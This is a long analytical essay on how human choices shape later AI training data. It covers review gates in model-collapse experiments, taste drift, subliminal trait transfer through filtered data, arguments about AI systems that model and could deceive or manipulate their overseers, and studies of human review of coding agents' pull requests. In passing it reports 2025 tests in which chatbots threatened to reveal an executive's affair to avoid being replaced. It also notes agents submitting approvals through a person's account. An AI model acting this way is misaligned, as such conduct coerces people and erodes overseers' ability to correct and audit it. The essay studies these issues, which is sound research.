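| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
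| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every policy, but the ranking of the policies is far less clear. Self-review gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, while on MBPP+ the unreviewed versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher than the gated ones shown here.

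Many of the gaps are also tiny. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's 7.3% and 7.9% differ by one problem. In another test, the researchers randomly reversed some of a fixed gate's decisions. Without reversals, the model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score. Reversing 5% of the decisions lowered that to 4%, but reversing 20% raised it to 26%. Random errors in a gate should not help, so scores must vary a good deal from run to run. The results are solid evidence of an overall decline, but not of how the gates rank.

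The fixed checks worked on the one thing they tested. After five rounds with Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the compile gate also passed a run test, compared with 33.4% without review and 32.0% with self-review. But the run test was lenient. In an analysis of 500 programs from the first round with a compile gate, 88.2% passed, but this included 76.2% that had stopped at a failed import, and only 12.0% ran cleanly. A compile gate selects code that compiles for the next model's training, but does not favour code that solves the problem.

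### Why self-review becomes a rubber stamp

Suppose a model writes a loop for some task 70% of the time and calls a built-in function the other 30%, and the two versions are otherwise alike. If the model keeps only the most probable quarter of its output, it keeps only loops. After training on them, it writes only loops. All its candidates then score about the same, so the gate can no longer select among them.

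The mathematics of the last stage is short. If the gate accepts everything the model writes at the same rate $\kappa$, the denominator of the formula is also $\kappa$, so

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\kappa}{\kappa} = p(x).$$

Training on approved programs is then the same as training on unreviewed ones. Song and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp regime. They also cite earlier research in which language models gave higher ratings to text in their own style, which would push a self-reviewing model toward this regime.

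The proof shows what happens once the scores are equal. It does not show that they become equal, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The share of programs that passed the probability gate rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth on SantaCoder, and by a similar amount on Qwen2.5-Coder. On StarCoder2 it hardly changed. The gate based on "good" and "bad" always kept 25%, so its pass rate could not rise. For that gate, the researchers report that the scores went up while correctness went down.

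An AI reviewer can avoid this if it stays close to an outside standard. Suppose that its acceptance rate for any program never differs from an outside reviewer's by more than $\varepsilon$, and that the outside reviewer accepts at least a share $z_0$ of what the model writes. The researchers prove that the two sets of accepted programs then differ by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0 - \varepsilon},$$

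on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means nothing in common. If the reviewers disagree by up to 5 percentage points and half the model's programs are acceptable, the bound is 0.22, so about 11% of the accepted programs could differ. If only a tenth are acceptable, the bound is 2 and guarantees nothing. The same reviewer therefore becomes less trustworthy as the model gets worse.

These results support the habits view where nobody adds judgement beyond automatic checks. They don't measure what a person would catch, since no person took part. The training was also harsher than training on a real corpus, because almost all the data in each round came from the model itself. With a filter and 5% fresh, verified code mixed in, the model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% with the same filter and no fresh code, and 36% with no filter. The results are too noisy to show that fresh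 code does harm, but 5% was clearly too little to prevent the decline.

### When people's tastes follow the model

A reviewer who reads AI code every day may come to regard its style as normal, whereas a compile check applies the same standard however many AI programs it has tested. Wei and colleagues modelled this possible shift in reviewers' judgment with two linked equations.

Each output $x$ has a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as tone and topic for a text. The users' current tastes are a list $w_t$ of the same kind, and the reward for an output is higher the better the two match. In each round, the model changes first:

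$$p_{t+1}(x) = s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x) + (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Here $s$ is the share of training data that users selected, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference data, and $H_t$ is the usual multiplier, calculated with the users' current tastes. Then the tastes change:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$ is the average feature list of the new model's outputs. Users' tastes thus move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards whatever the model now produces.

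An example shows the effect of the second equation. Suppose users have no preference between two styles, but the first model writes style A 60% of the time. Suppose also that there is no reference data, users see unlimited candidates, their tastes move halfway towards the model's mix of styles each round, and they discriminate as sharply as in the paper's main experiments. Selection changes nothing in the first round because nobody prefers either style. But users have now seen more of A, so their tastes lean slightly towards it. The share of A rises to 71% in the second round, 90% in the third and 99% in the fourth.

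Nobody wanted style A at the beginning, and if the first model had favoured style B, B would have taken over. With $\beta = 0.01$, the rate in the paper's experiments, A takes over more slowly, passing 90% in the 17th round. The corpus used to train a later model would then contain overwhelming evidence that people prefer A. People would prefer A by then, but only because of the first model's habit.

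Wei and colleagues call this outcome "winner lock-in". They proved that without reference data, each output with distinct features has a stable endpoint where the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it. The proof guarantees lock-in only for an output that starts far ahead. If the outputs share no features, that output must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users must already largely prefer it.

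Their image experiment supports the habits view less than it seems to. The generator that came to make mostly airplanes had simulated users who liked airplanes from the start, and when the users started out liking cats, it made cats. The generator began with roughly equal numbers of each class, so the initial bias came from the users' taste. The preference view predicts the same result. Indifferent users and a model that starts out favoring some classes would separate the two views, but the only support for that case comes from the equations.

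How far real tastes drift is also uncertain. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about, and in which AI help made people's creative work more alike. These studies concern writing, and a maintainer with strict rules about what belongs in a library may be harder to influence. The second equation also includes nothing that pulls tastes back, though real people have reasons for their preferences and see plenty of work that no model wrote.

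### What reference data does to drifting tastes

With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point, as it did when tastes were fixed. In the runs with 90% real photographs, users who first liked airplanes and users who first liked cats ended up with similar generators.

The theorem behind this requires far more reference data than was enough in the experiment. At a mild setting, where users' rewards can differ by no more than 2 between any two outputs, reference data must make up over 99.7% of training. At the experiment's sharper setting, the share of selected outputs would have to be less than one part in ten billion. The researchers say their constants are worst-case figures.

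Once the system settles, neither equation changes anything, so the second one reduces to $w = \bar{\varphi}(p)$, which means users want exactly the average of what the model produces. Where the system settles depends on the reference data, its share of training, and how users choose, but not on users' original tastes. If tastes do drift in this way, reference data prevents a runaway, but human goals reach the later model mainly through that data.

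Whoever assembles that data then has a lot of power over the outcome. The researchers set a target that frogs, horses, ships and trucks should each make up at least 8% of the generator's images, although its users initially liked airplanes. When an even mix of real photographs made up half the training data, all four classes fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. Raising the real share to 80% met the target. So did a specially chosen mix of real photographs that made up 33% of the training data, at about two thirds of the cost of the 80% option.

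Some of the people choosing outputs may also be hostile. Wei and Zhang considered a company that pays people to use a rival's service and select outputs that the rival's ordinary users would dislike. In their image experiments, targeted choices led the generator to produce mostly the classes that the simulated users liked least. Random interference on the same scale did less harm. Adding a limited amount of real data moved the generator back towards the real photographs, but not towards what the simulated users wanted.

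### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in their outputs, and called this *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A *teacher* model receives the instruction "You love cats" and then continues lists of numbers. Software discards any answer that refers to the trait. A *student*, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student is much more likely to name cats when asked about its favourite animal. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

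Blank and colleagues explain this with *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They found that the instruction about cats acts much like one such vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student trained to pick the same numbers acquires nearly the same vector, and with it the fondness for cats. When they undid the student's change in the direction of that vector, more than half of the effect disappeared. For four of the 16 animals they tested, the vector could not make the original model favour the animal, and students did not acquire those four preferences.

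The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student come from the same pretrained model. A vector's side effects on number lists are specific to its model. For example, vectors from Qwen helped to predict Qwen's lists, but vectors from another model, OLMo, made those predictions worse.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. They found no effect when they trained the whole model. The effect also weakened when the instructions changed. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instruction as in training, but in 12.9% when given none. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

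Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. But other restrictions on training, such as penalties for large changes, also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is not the only cause. Adding new lists strengthened it too, but repeating old ones did not. The effect still appeared with full training, though it needed orders of magnitude more lists than with a very small add-on.

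How much this matters for later models is unclear. Pretraining adjusts the whole model, which weakens the effect, but it uses an enormous amount of data, which strengthens it. In the experiments, the student's fine-tuning data all came from one teacher with one trait, while adopted outputs in a real corpus come from many models and are mixed with a great deal of other material. The teacher and student must also share a base, which rules out many cases. A rival company that trains a new model from scratch doesn't start from the base of the model that wrote the adopted code, though a company that updates its own base with newly collected code might.

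Other traits depend less on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In a variant called *phantom transfer*, a teacher that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions in plain language. Even after filters remove every answer that refers to the favoured subject, the preference can reach students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of it by reading the answers, which suggests that the traces are in the meaning of the text. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that none of the defences in the original study could detect the bias reliably.

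*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a similar result for identity. The researchers told a Qwen model that it was some other AI system, removed all the names from its output, and trained a student model from Google's Gemma family on the rest. For all five identities they tried, the student ranked the assigned one first when asked who it was. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly, though the effect grew with more data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the teacher's often strengthen in the student too, sometimes more than the teacher's original trait.

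Reviewers can't select against a trait they can't see in the output. If they accept programs with the trait as often as programs without it, review doesn't change how common it is. Automatic filters have the same limitation unless they check for the specific trace the trait leaves.

Researchers planted most of these traits on purpose, which makes them easy to measure but unlike a model's ordinary habits. The identity study's controls provide evidence closer to those habits. Output from a Qwen model with no assigned trait can already shift a student's behaviour, so the researchers had to measure every planted trait in their Gemma students against students trained on ordinary Qwen output rather than an untrained Gemma.

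## The view that the signal is a leak into systems meant to know little about people

People who hold the preference view usually want more human judgement to reach later models, as do people who hold the habits view. Some AI safety researchers want less of it, at least in systems built for technical work. They propose systems that are very good at a narrow task, such as proving theorems or predicting how proteins fold, but have no model of humans. On this view, human choices in such a system's training data are contamination.

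In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made the case for AI systems that know little about people. They did not think their arguments were decisive, but they wanted more work on such systems. Nearly all the practical safety research of the time had human modelling built in, usually because the system learned from people's approval.

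### Why approval is a weaker check on a system that models people

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. A system that learns from people's reactions learns mainly what they approve of.

Their example is an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has information only about transport, the designs probably look good because they are good, but if it also has information about what engineers like, some may look good because they match those preferences.

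Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If a bad design fools them 10% of the time, an approved design is good with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the system has learned what engineers approve of, and its bad designs now pass 80% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 before any review.

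Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the argument in the Alignment Newsletter by comparing human approval to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training to measure what a model has learned. A system that models humans may already have optimized for the test. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point with the example of a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the textbook. They state it more formally using *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more mutual information a system's outputs share with the human judgement meant to check them, the less independent the check is.

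Removing the human model doesn't entirely solve the problem. Engineers who reject a flawed design will fix the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may have a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, because it acts less often.

### Bugs and manipulation

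Their other main worry is that a mistake does more damage in a system that has learned what people care about. The toy example is a sign error, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, during the fine-tuning of GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural, so training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings while keeping its English fluent. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The same error in a theorem prover would presumably have produced failed proofs.

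A system that knows human psychology could also work out which mistakes people make, which loopholes they overlook and how they would react to the system. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. More speculatively, they add that other actors could try to control a system by threatening what it values, and that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

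One critic of the claim about closeness pointed out that a statistical model that predicts whether the police will solve a crime is not close to being able to commit a perfect crime. The objection seems right if "close" means that one program easily turns into the other. In a recorded conversation with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant said that what matters is how similar the two programs look to an overseer. With enough work on inspection tools, people might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. Garrabrant had much less hope that they could tell a system that models its overseers to help them from one that models them to deceive them. If the system is not supposed to think about people at all, any sign that it does is a warning. By then Garrabrant considered this the strongest reason for avoiding human models, though the 2019 post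 had left it out.

### An AI trained only on science and engineering

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, described a version of the idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and use inspection tools to make sure it was not modelling anything else. The model could still be extremely valuable, since protein folding and nanotechnology involve hard problems that are not about people. It would also lack the detailed knowledge of human behaviour needed to trick anyone very effectively.

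Hubinger listed several weaknesses of STEM AI. The most capable systems might still pursue goals that conflict with human ones. A model limited to technical questions could also build a less limited one. And STEM AI could not help make other AI systems do what people want, because its safety depends on not modeling people. The world might then get powerful technology without understanding AI any better.

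The proposal also assumes that developers can find enough problems and solutions from which a model would learn almost nothing about people, and adopted outputs make these harder to find.

### From puzzles to merged lemmas

Kumar and Garrabrant warned that technical material might not be free of information about people. They write that even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain some information about the human purposes behind them, and that a collection of puzzles contains information about its designers. They also mention research on inferring preferences from the state of a world that people have already shaped.

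They were discussing tasks that people set, and neither they nor Hubinger considered AI outputs that people had kept. The 2021 conversation came a little closer when Donald Hobson remarked from the audience that a system learning from people would pick up side channels even if those people were only solving equations. Garrabrant agreed in theory, but thought such a system might achieve something great before the side channels interfered. Extending the argument to outputs that people keep is therefore an inference, though a small one.

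Mathlib shows which parts of mathematics people have thought worth formalizing. It also shows that they like to split long arguments into named pieces and to choose names that let a reader guess the statement. A capable model trained only on Mathlib might conclude that the library's readers have short memories. Mathlib would show most of this even if people had written every line.

General public code probably reveals a lot more, because much of it is about people. The software behind shops, games and advertising includes price experiments, reminders timed to bring users back, and warnings before an irreversible step, so even a corpus with no prose can contain a fair amount about how people behave.

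Adoption adds a record of which outputs got past a reviewer. In terms of the exam, adopted outputs are past papers with the passing answers. Suppose that 80% of a model's programs are sound, 10% have a flaw that reviewers notice four times in five, and 10% have a flaw that they never notice. Reviewers catch 40% of the flawed programs. If the next model trains on the accepted programs and reproduces them in proportion, the same reviewers catch 13% of its flawed programs, and 3% in the generation after that. By then, flawed programs have fallen from 20% of the total to under 12%, but a reviewer's approval barely changes the odds that a program is sound.

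Selection by reviewers would affect even a system that had no model of humans. It is the outer loop that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, except that each pass is a generation of models instead of a round of debugging. By their reasoning, an outer loop is the milder form of the problem.

Formal proofs are less affected than ordinary code, because a correctly working checker rejects false proofs no matter how many merged lemmas a model has trained on. But a model could come to write more misleading statements, like the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, if reviewers kept missing them.

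The models that write adopted outputs were trained on the web, so they also contain a great deal of information about people. Some of it might pass to a narrow system along with the proofs, as a preference for cats passed through lists of numbers in experiments, but nobody has shown that a body of knowledge about human psychology can pass the way that simple preference did. The comparison is also weaker for a narrow system trained from scratch, because it would not share a base model with GPT-5.1.

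### Tastes in artefacts and knowledge of minds

Someone who knows that Mathlib's maintainers prefer general statements and tidy names knows something about proofs, but that knowledge is not much help in frightening, flattering or misleading a maintainer. Doing that requires knowing what the person believes, what would change their mind, and what they would fail to notice. The best reply to the leak view is that preferences about style and usefulness reveal little about the first two. A system could judge lemmas very well without knowing that maintainers get tired or want to be liked.

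The reply is weaker on what people fail to notice, for the reason given above. It also fails if the corpus includes the discussions around the outputs. A pull request page shows people disagreeing, trying to persuade each other and sometimes giving way, followed by the outcome. A model trained on thousands of these pages could learn which kinds of explanation get a doubtful change accepted. Review discussions are therefore worth collecting if a developer wants a model to learn human preferences. Developers who want a model that knows little about people should exclude these discussions before they consider excluding the lemmas.

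### Shah's objections

Shah's first objection, in 2019, was that a system without a model of humans would not be very useful. Shah argued that picking out what people want takes a great many bits of information, each of which halves the set of goals or behaviours the system might have. A system with all those bits would understand people well. On this argument, leaving out human models would make sense only in unusual futures, such as one where a group is far enough ahead to settle for a weaker system, or one where all developers agree to hold back.

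Another objection is that useful oversight can also give a system information about people. In the 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that feedback on a system's reasoning gives it more of this information than feedback on its results. The result of a physics calculation can be right or wrong without reference to anyone. But nobody has written down a human-independent standard for good reasoning, so people's judgements of a system's reasoning reveal a lot about the people themselves. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but admitted that the number was made up. In a system for sales or marketing, it might add only 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people. Shah accepted the extra information because the feedback could catch a system learning the wrong way to think.

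Adopted outputs mostly carry feedback on results, because the corpus contains a proof, for example, but not the maintainer's view of how the model found it. By Shah's account, they should therefore leak less information about people than direct supervision would. Shah also held that the task has the most influence on how much a system models people, and wanted AI developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing, whatever training method they use. By that standard, merged Lean proofs look fairly harmless, but marketing software doesn't, whoever wrote it.

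Both thought the plan without human models would probably fail. Shah thought the alternative, training with close human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also had only limited trust in a STEM AI. If it became far more intelligent than people and wanted resources, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

Garrabrant answered that the first plan risks a system that learns to reason in an alien way because nobody showed it how, while the second risks a system that can manipulate its overseers without their noticing. Garrabrant did not claim to know which was worse. Far fewer people were working on the first plan, so research on it was more likely to find something useful. This is a good reason to fund that research, but it doesn't support the idea that a small leak would ruin the plan.

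### How much information, and of what kind

The information that review decisions can add has a rough upper limit. About 72% of the 15,895 versions of code in the MathlibPR dataset are labeled "accepted". A yes-or-no outcome with those odds carries at most 0.86 bits, so all the outcomes together carry at most about 13,600 bits, or 1.7 kilobytes, which is roughly a page of plain text. A model trained only on the accepted versions gets no more than this from the decisions if the candidates don't depend on reviewers' tastes. Candidates written by people who know those tastes carry more information.

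A page of text is very little compared with a library of 2.5 million lines, which supports those who are not worried. But the content matters more than the amount, since a page about how a named maintainer reacts to pressure would be worse than a thousand pages on naming conventions. The argument about independent audits concerns information that predicts which errors reviewers will miss, and even a little of it could do harm if the same reviewers later check the system. The argument about manipulation would require a good deal of material about beliefs and emotions, which proofs and most scientific code don't contain.

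Garrabrant's later argument depends on whether an overseer can still recognize when a system is thinking about people. Traces of taste in naming would not prevent that unless inspection tools mistook them for something worse. But another participant in the 2019 debate worried that reducing the total amount of human modelling would leave the remainder implicit and hard to understand, and adopted outputs are a source of that remainder. Shah mainly asks whether the leak is large compared with the information about people that the task and the oversight already supply, and in a supervised system it almost certainly isn't.

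### Proposals to filter people out of training data

Developers have shown since 2025 that they can remove knowledge of a subject from a model by filtering its pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy relative to random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities and preserved its beneficial abilities. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. EleutherAI reported that models trained with the best version of the filter scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, without notable losses elsewhere. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed fragments of text instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject.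 Its largest filtered models were as weak at medicine as if they had trained on it with 7,000 times less computing power.

These filters target dangerous technical knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of what Hubinger had in mind. Other filters target text about AI. The forum post *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, for example, proposes removing stories and research about AIs that turn against people. In the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removing discussion of AI gave only marginal gains over adding positive examples.

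Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, comes closest to proposing a ban on AI models of people. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* asks lawmakers to forbid developers from training on behavioural economics and neuroscience, including research on loss aversion, anchoring and framing effects. Companies would have to document compliance and open random samples of their data to inspection. The article begins with 2025 tests in which chatbots learned that an executive planned to replace them and often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The ban would probably not have prevented this, because it would still allow training on novels and news stories, many of which show that people fear exposure. Skladany concedes that AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks this is no reason to give up.

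Filtering also faces a political objection. Skladany cites China's removal of topics such as Tiananmen Square as proof that scrubbing data is feasible, but *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) treats the same kind of filtering as the danger. It adds that whoever filters a public dataset also influences other models trained on it, without their developers knowing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the practical difficulty that experiments on curating pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

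None of these filters would remove the traces of adoption, because they select by subject and the Grönwall lemma is not about people. A developer could drop every file known to be AI-written, but the remaining human-written files would reveal at least as much about human tastes. A more thorough method is to avoid data shaped by human choices. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds that a program generates, and Garrabrant later gave the example of a system that learns Go without modelling people. In mathematics, a model could invent its own statements and train on whatever proofs Lean accepts. It would then have only logic to guide its choice among endless true statements, and would be as likely to prove facts that nobody will ever need as the Grönwall lemma.

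## How much human judgement goes into merging AI-written code

The amount of human judgement that goes into adopting an AI output is easiest to check for code, because many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where pull requests and the discussion around them are public.

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not whether anybody read the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of a small London startup that relies heavily on *coding agents*, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks and submit the results themselves. The startup required an approval from someone other than the author. Of its 263 merges in October 2026, 71 relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and the records don't show who decided. The proportion at one company is weak evidence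 about others, but any project whose agents work through people's accounts has the same gap in its records.

### The dataset behind most studies

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan built from public GitHub activity. Its main release has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025, submitted by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Codex submitted 87% of them. Researchers usually keep only repositories with at least 100 or 500 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects. The lower threshold leaves 33,596 pull requests, under 4% of the total, so the detailed findings describe popular projects, not the repositories where agents submit most of their code. The dataset also leaves out private company code and everything that newer agents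 have written since.

AIDev identifies agent-written code by traces such as a branch name that starts with "codex/", a bot account, or a line that credits Claude as co-author. It misses agent code that people submit without such a trace, and it includes some code that people wrote. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had done all the work in 6.2%. The remaining histories were unclear.

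The comparison group has the same problem. AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests from the first half of 2025 that are labelled as human. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of them because bots or agents had written them.

### Merges with no visible discussion

In repositories with at least 500 stars, AIDev has 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected agent pull requests, a merge rate of 61%. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed and read 364 of the merged ones by hand. In 79.1% they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a change or made one. Reviewers gave feedback that the agent then acted on in 7.7%, and added their own code in another 7.7%. The rest had too little evidence to classify. Reviewers had visibly shaped 29 of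 the 49 Copilot merges in the sample but only 1 of the 167 Codex merges.

Much of that gap probably comes from who opens the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. The data came from a later version of AIDev that runs to October 2025 and adds Google's agent Jules. Copilot, Devin and Jules submit work from bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit from the account of the person who gave them the task. Of the merged pull requests, that same person merged 81% for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor.

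Of the 306 self-merges in the sample, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those have no comment from any person. In one, the owner of an audio library took four minutes to merge a 19-line Codex fix meant to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it. The code never saves the value it later checks for, so the program recomputes the spectrogram every time.

A silent merge can still follow careful review. Someone who works with Codex can read the result, ask for another attempt or discard it before opening a pull request. A person who rejects two drafts and submits the third has made the kind of choice that the preference view depends on, but GitHub doesn't record it. The public record therefore gives a minimum for human judgement in self-merged code, and the true amount could be much higher.

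### What the review figures count

Published figures on how often people review agents' code seem to contradict each other, mainly because they count different things.

| Finding | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 61.4% had no review | 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, in repositories with at least 100 stars; reviews by people or AI | Duma and colleagues |
| 57.6% had only AI reviewers, 8.1% only human ones | The 6,835 agent pull requests that had a review, in repositories that also appear in the human sample | Duma and colleagues |
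| 79.1% had no visible feedback or reviewer changes | 364 merged agent pull requests, read by hand | Peralta and colleagues |
| 89% had a review or comment from another account | 1,059 agent pull requests in five busy repositories | Qi and colleagues |

The 61.4% covers reviews of any kind, and 84% of the same pull requests had no recorded review by a person. The 89% is high partly because it includes comments that AI tools wrote and posted from a maintainer's account. In crewAI, one of the five repositories, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests have such a comment, and for 162 of those 220 it is the only response from anyone other than the submitter.

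The 8.1% is the share of reviewed pull requests that had only human reviewers. Another 34.3% of the reviewed ones had both human and AI reviewers. When unreviewed pull requests are included, people visibly took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones in the same repositories. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human work. AI-only review was nearly as common for human code. It resembles the training experiments in which models reviewed their own code, except that a person can still overrule the reviewer.

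*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, among contributors without permission to change the repository themselves, 82.7% of human pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agent pull requests. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. Both can be true, because the first measures whether a review starts and the second how many rounds it takes.

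Human review of agent pull requests has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected full pull request histories from a different set of repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share without review had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human pull requests.

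Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author checking their own work. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so projects may be requiring review more often while each reviewer looks less closely.

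### What approval depends on

An approval from someone other than the submitter is better evidence of judgement than a comment. Qi and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five repositories that had many of both. Almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin.

| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone else | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
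| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Agent and human pull requests are merged equally often once approved. Most of the gap in merge rates comes from human authors who merge their own work without approval, which a bot account usually can't do. Later models are trained only on the code that projects merged, and in projects like these, the merged AI code has passed more outside review than the merged human code. By these figures, someone other than the author had approved about 81% of the merged agent pull requests, but only 64% of the merged human ones.

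Approval does not always depend on the code. Devin proposed deleting two lines in crewAI that put the same tool results into a prompt twice. The request got an AI-written review but nobody approved it, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

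Projects also accept pull requests much more often from agents whose work they have merged many times before. For performance fixes, projects accepted 37% when they had never received a pull request from that agent, 31% when they had received some but merged none, and 70% when they had already merged 20 or more. The share of earlier agent pull requests a project had merged, counting all agents, predicted acceptance better than any feature of the fix. The type of problem, the tests and the reported measurements made no detectable difference.

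Merged fixes did differ from rejected ones in how much old code they deleted. Deletions made up 26% of changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. This difference held within the same agent and within the same repository. An AI judge compared 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from one repository and one agent, and preferred the merged fix in 33, mostly because it was easier to read and added less machinery. The judge may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, but the result suggests that merges contain some information about taste.

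The size of that effect can be calculated for fixes that add a new file to the product's code. They make up 24% of rejected fixes but 15% of merged ones. Projects merged 57% of all proposed fixes, so about 19% of proposed fixes added a file. Selection reduced that share from 19% to 15%, a multiplier of about 0.8. Differences between agents account for some of the reduction, so the effect of reviewers' taste alone is probably smaller.

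High acceptance rates also limit how much selection can do. In the earlier formula for accepting or rejecting single outputs, selection multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its acceptance rate divided by the average rate. No acceptance rate exceeds 100%, so where projects accept 96% of what an agent submits, no kind of output can become more than about 1.04 times as common. Projects that merged over 91% of other agent pull requests accepted 96% of Codex's performance fixes. Very low acceptance leaves room for strong selection, but projects that had merged 40% or less of earlier agent work seemed to reject most of it whatever the code looked like. The share of deleted lines made a clear difference only in projects between these two groups, which decide case by case and received 55% of the fixes with a known earlier merge rate.

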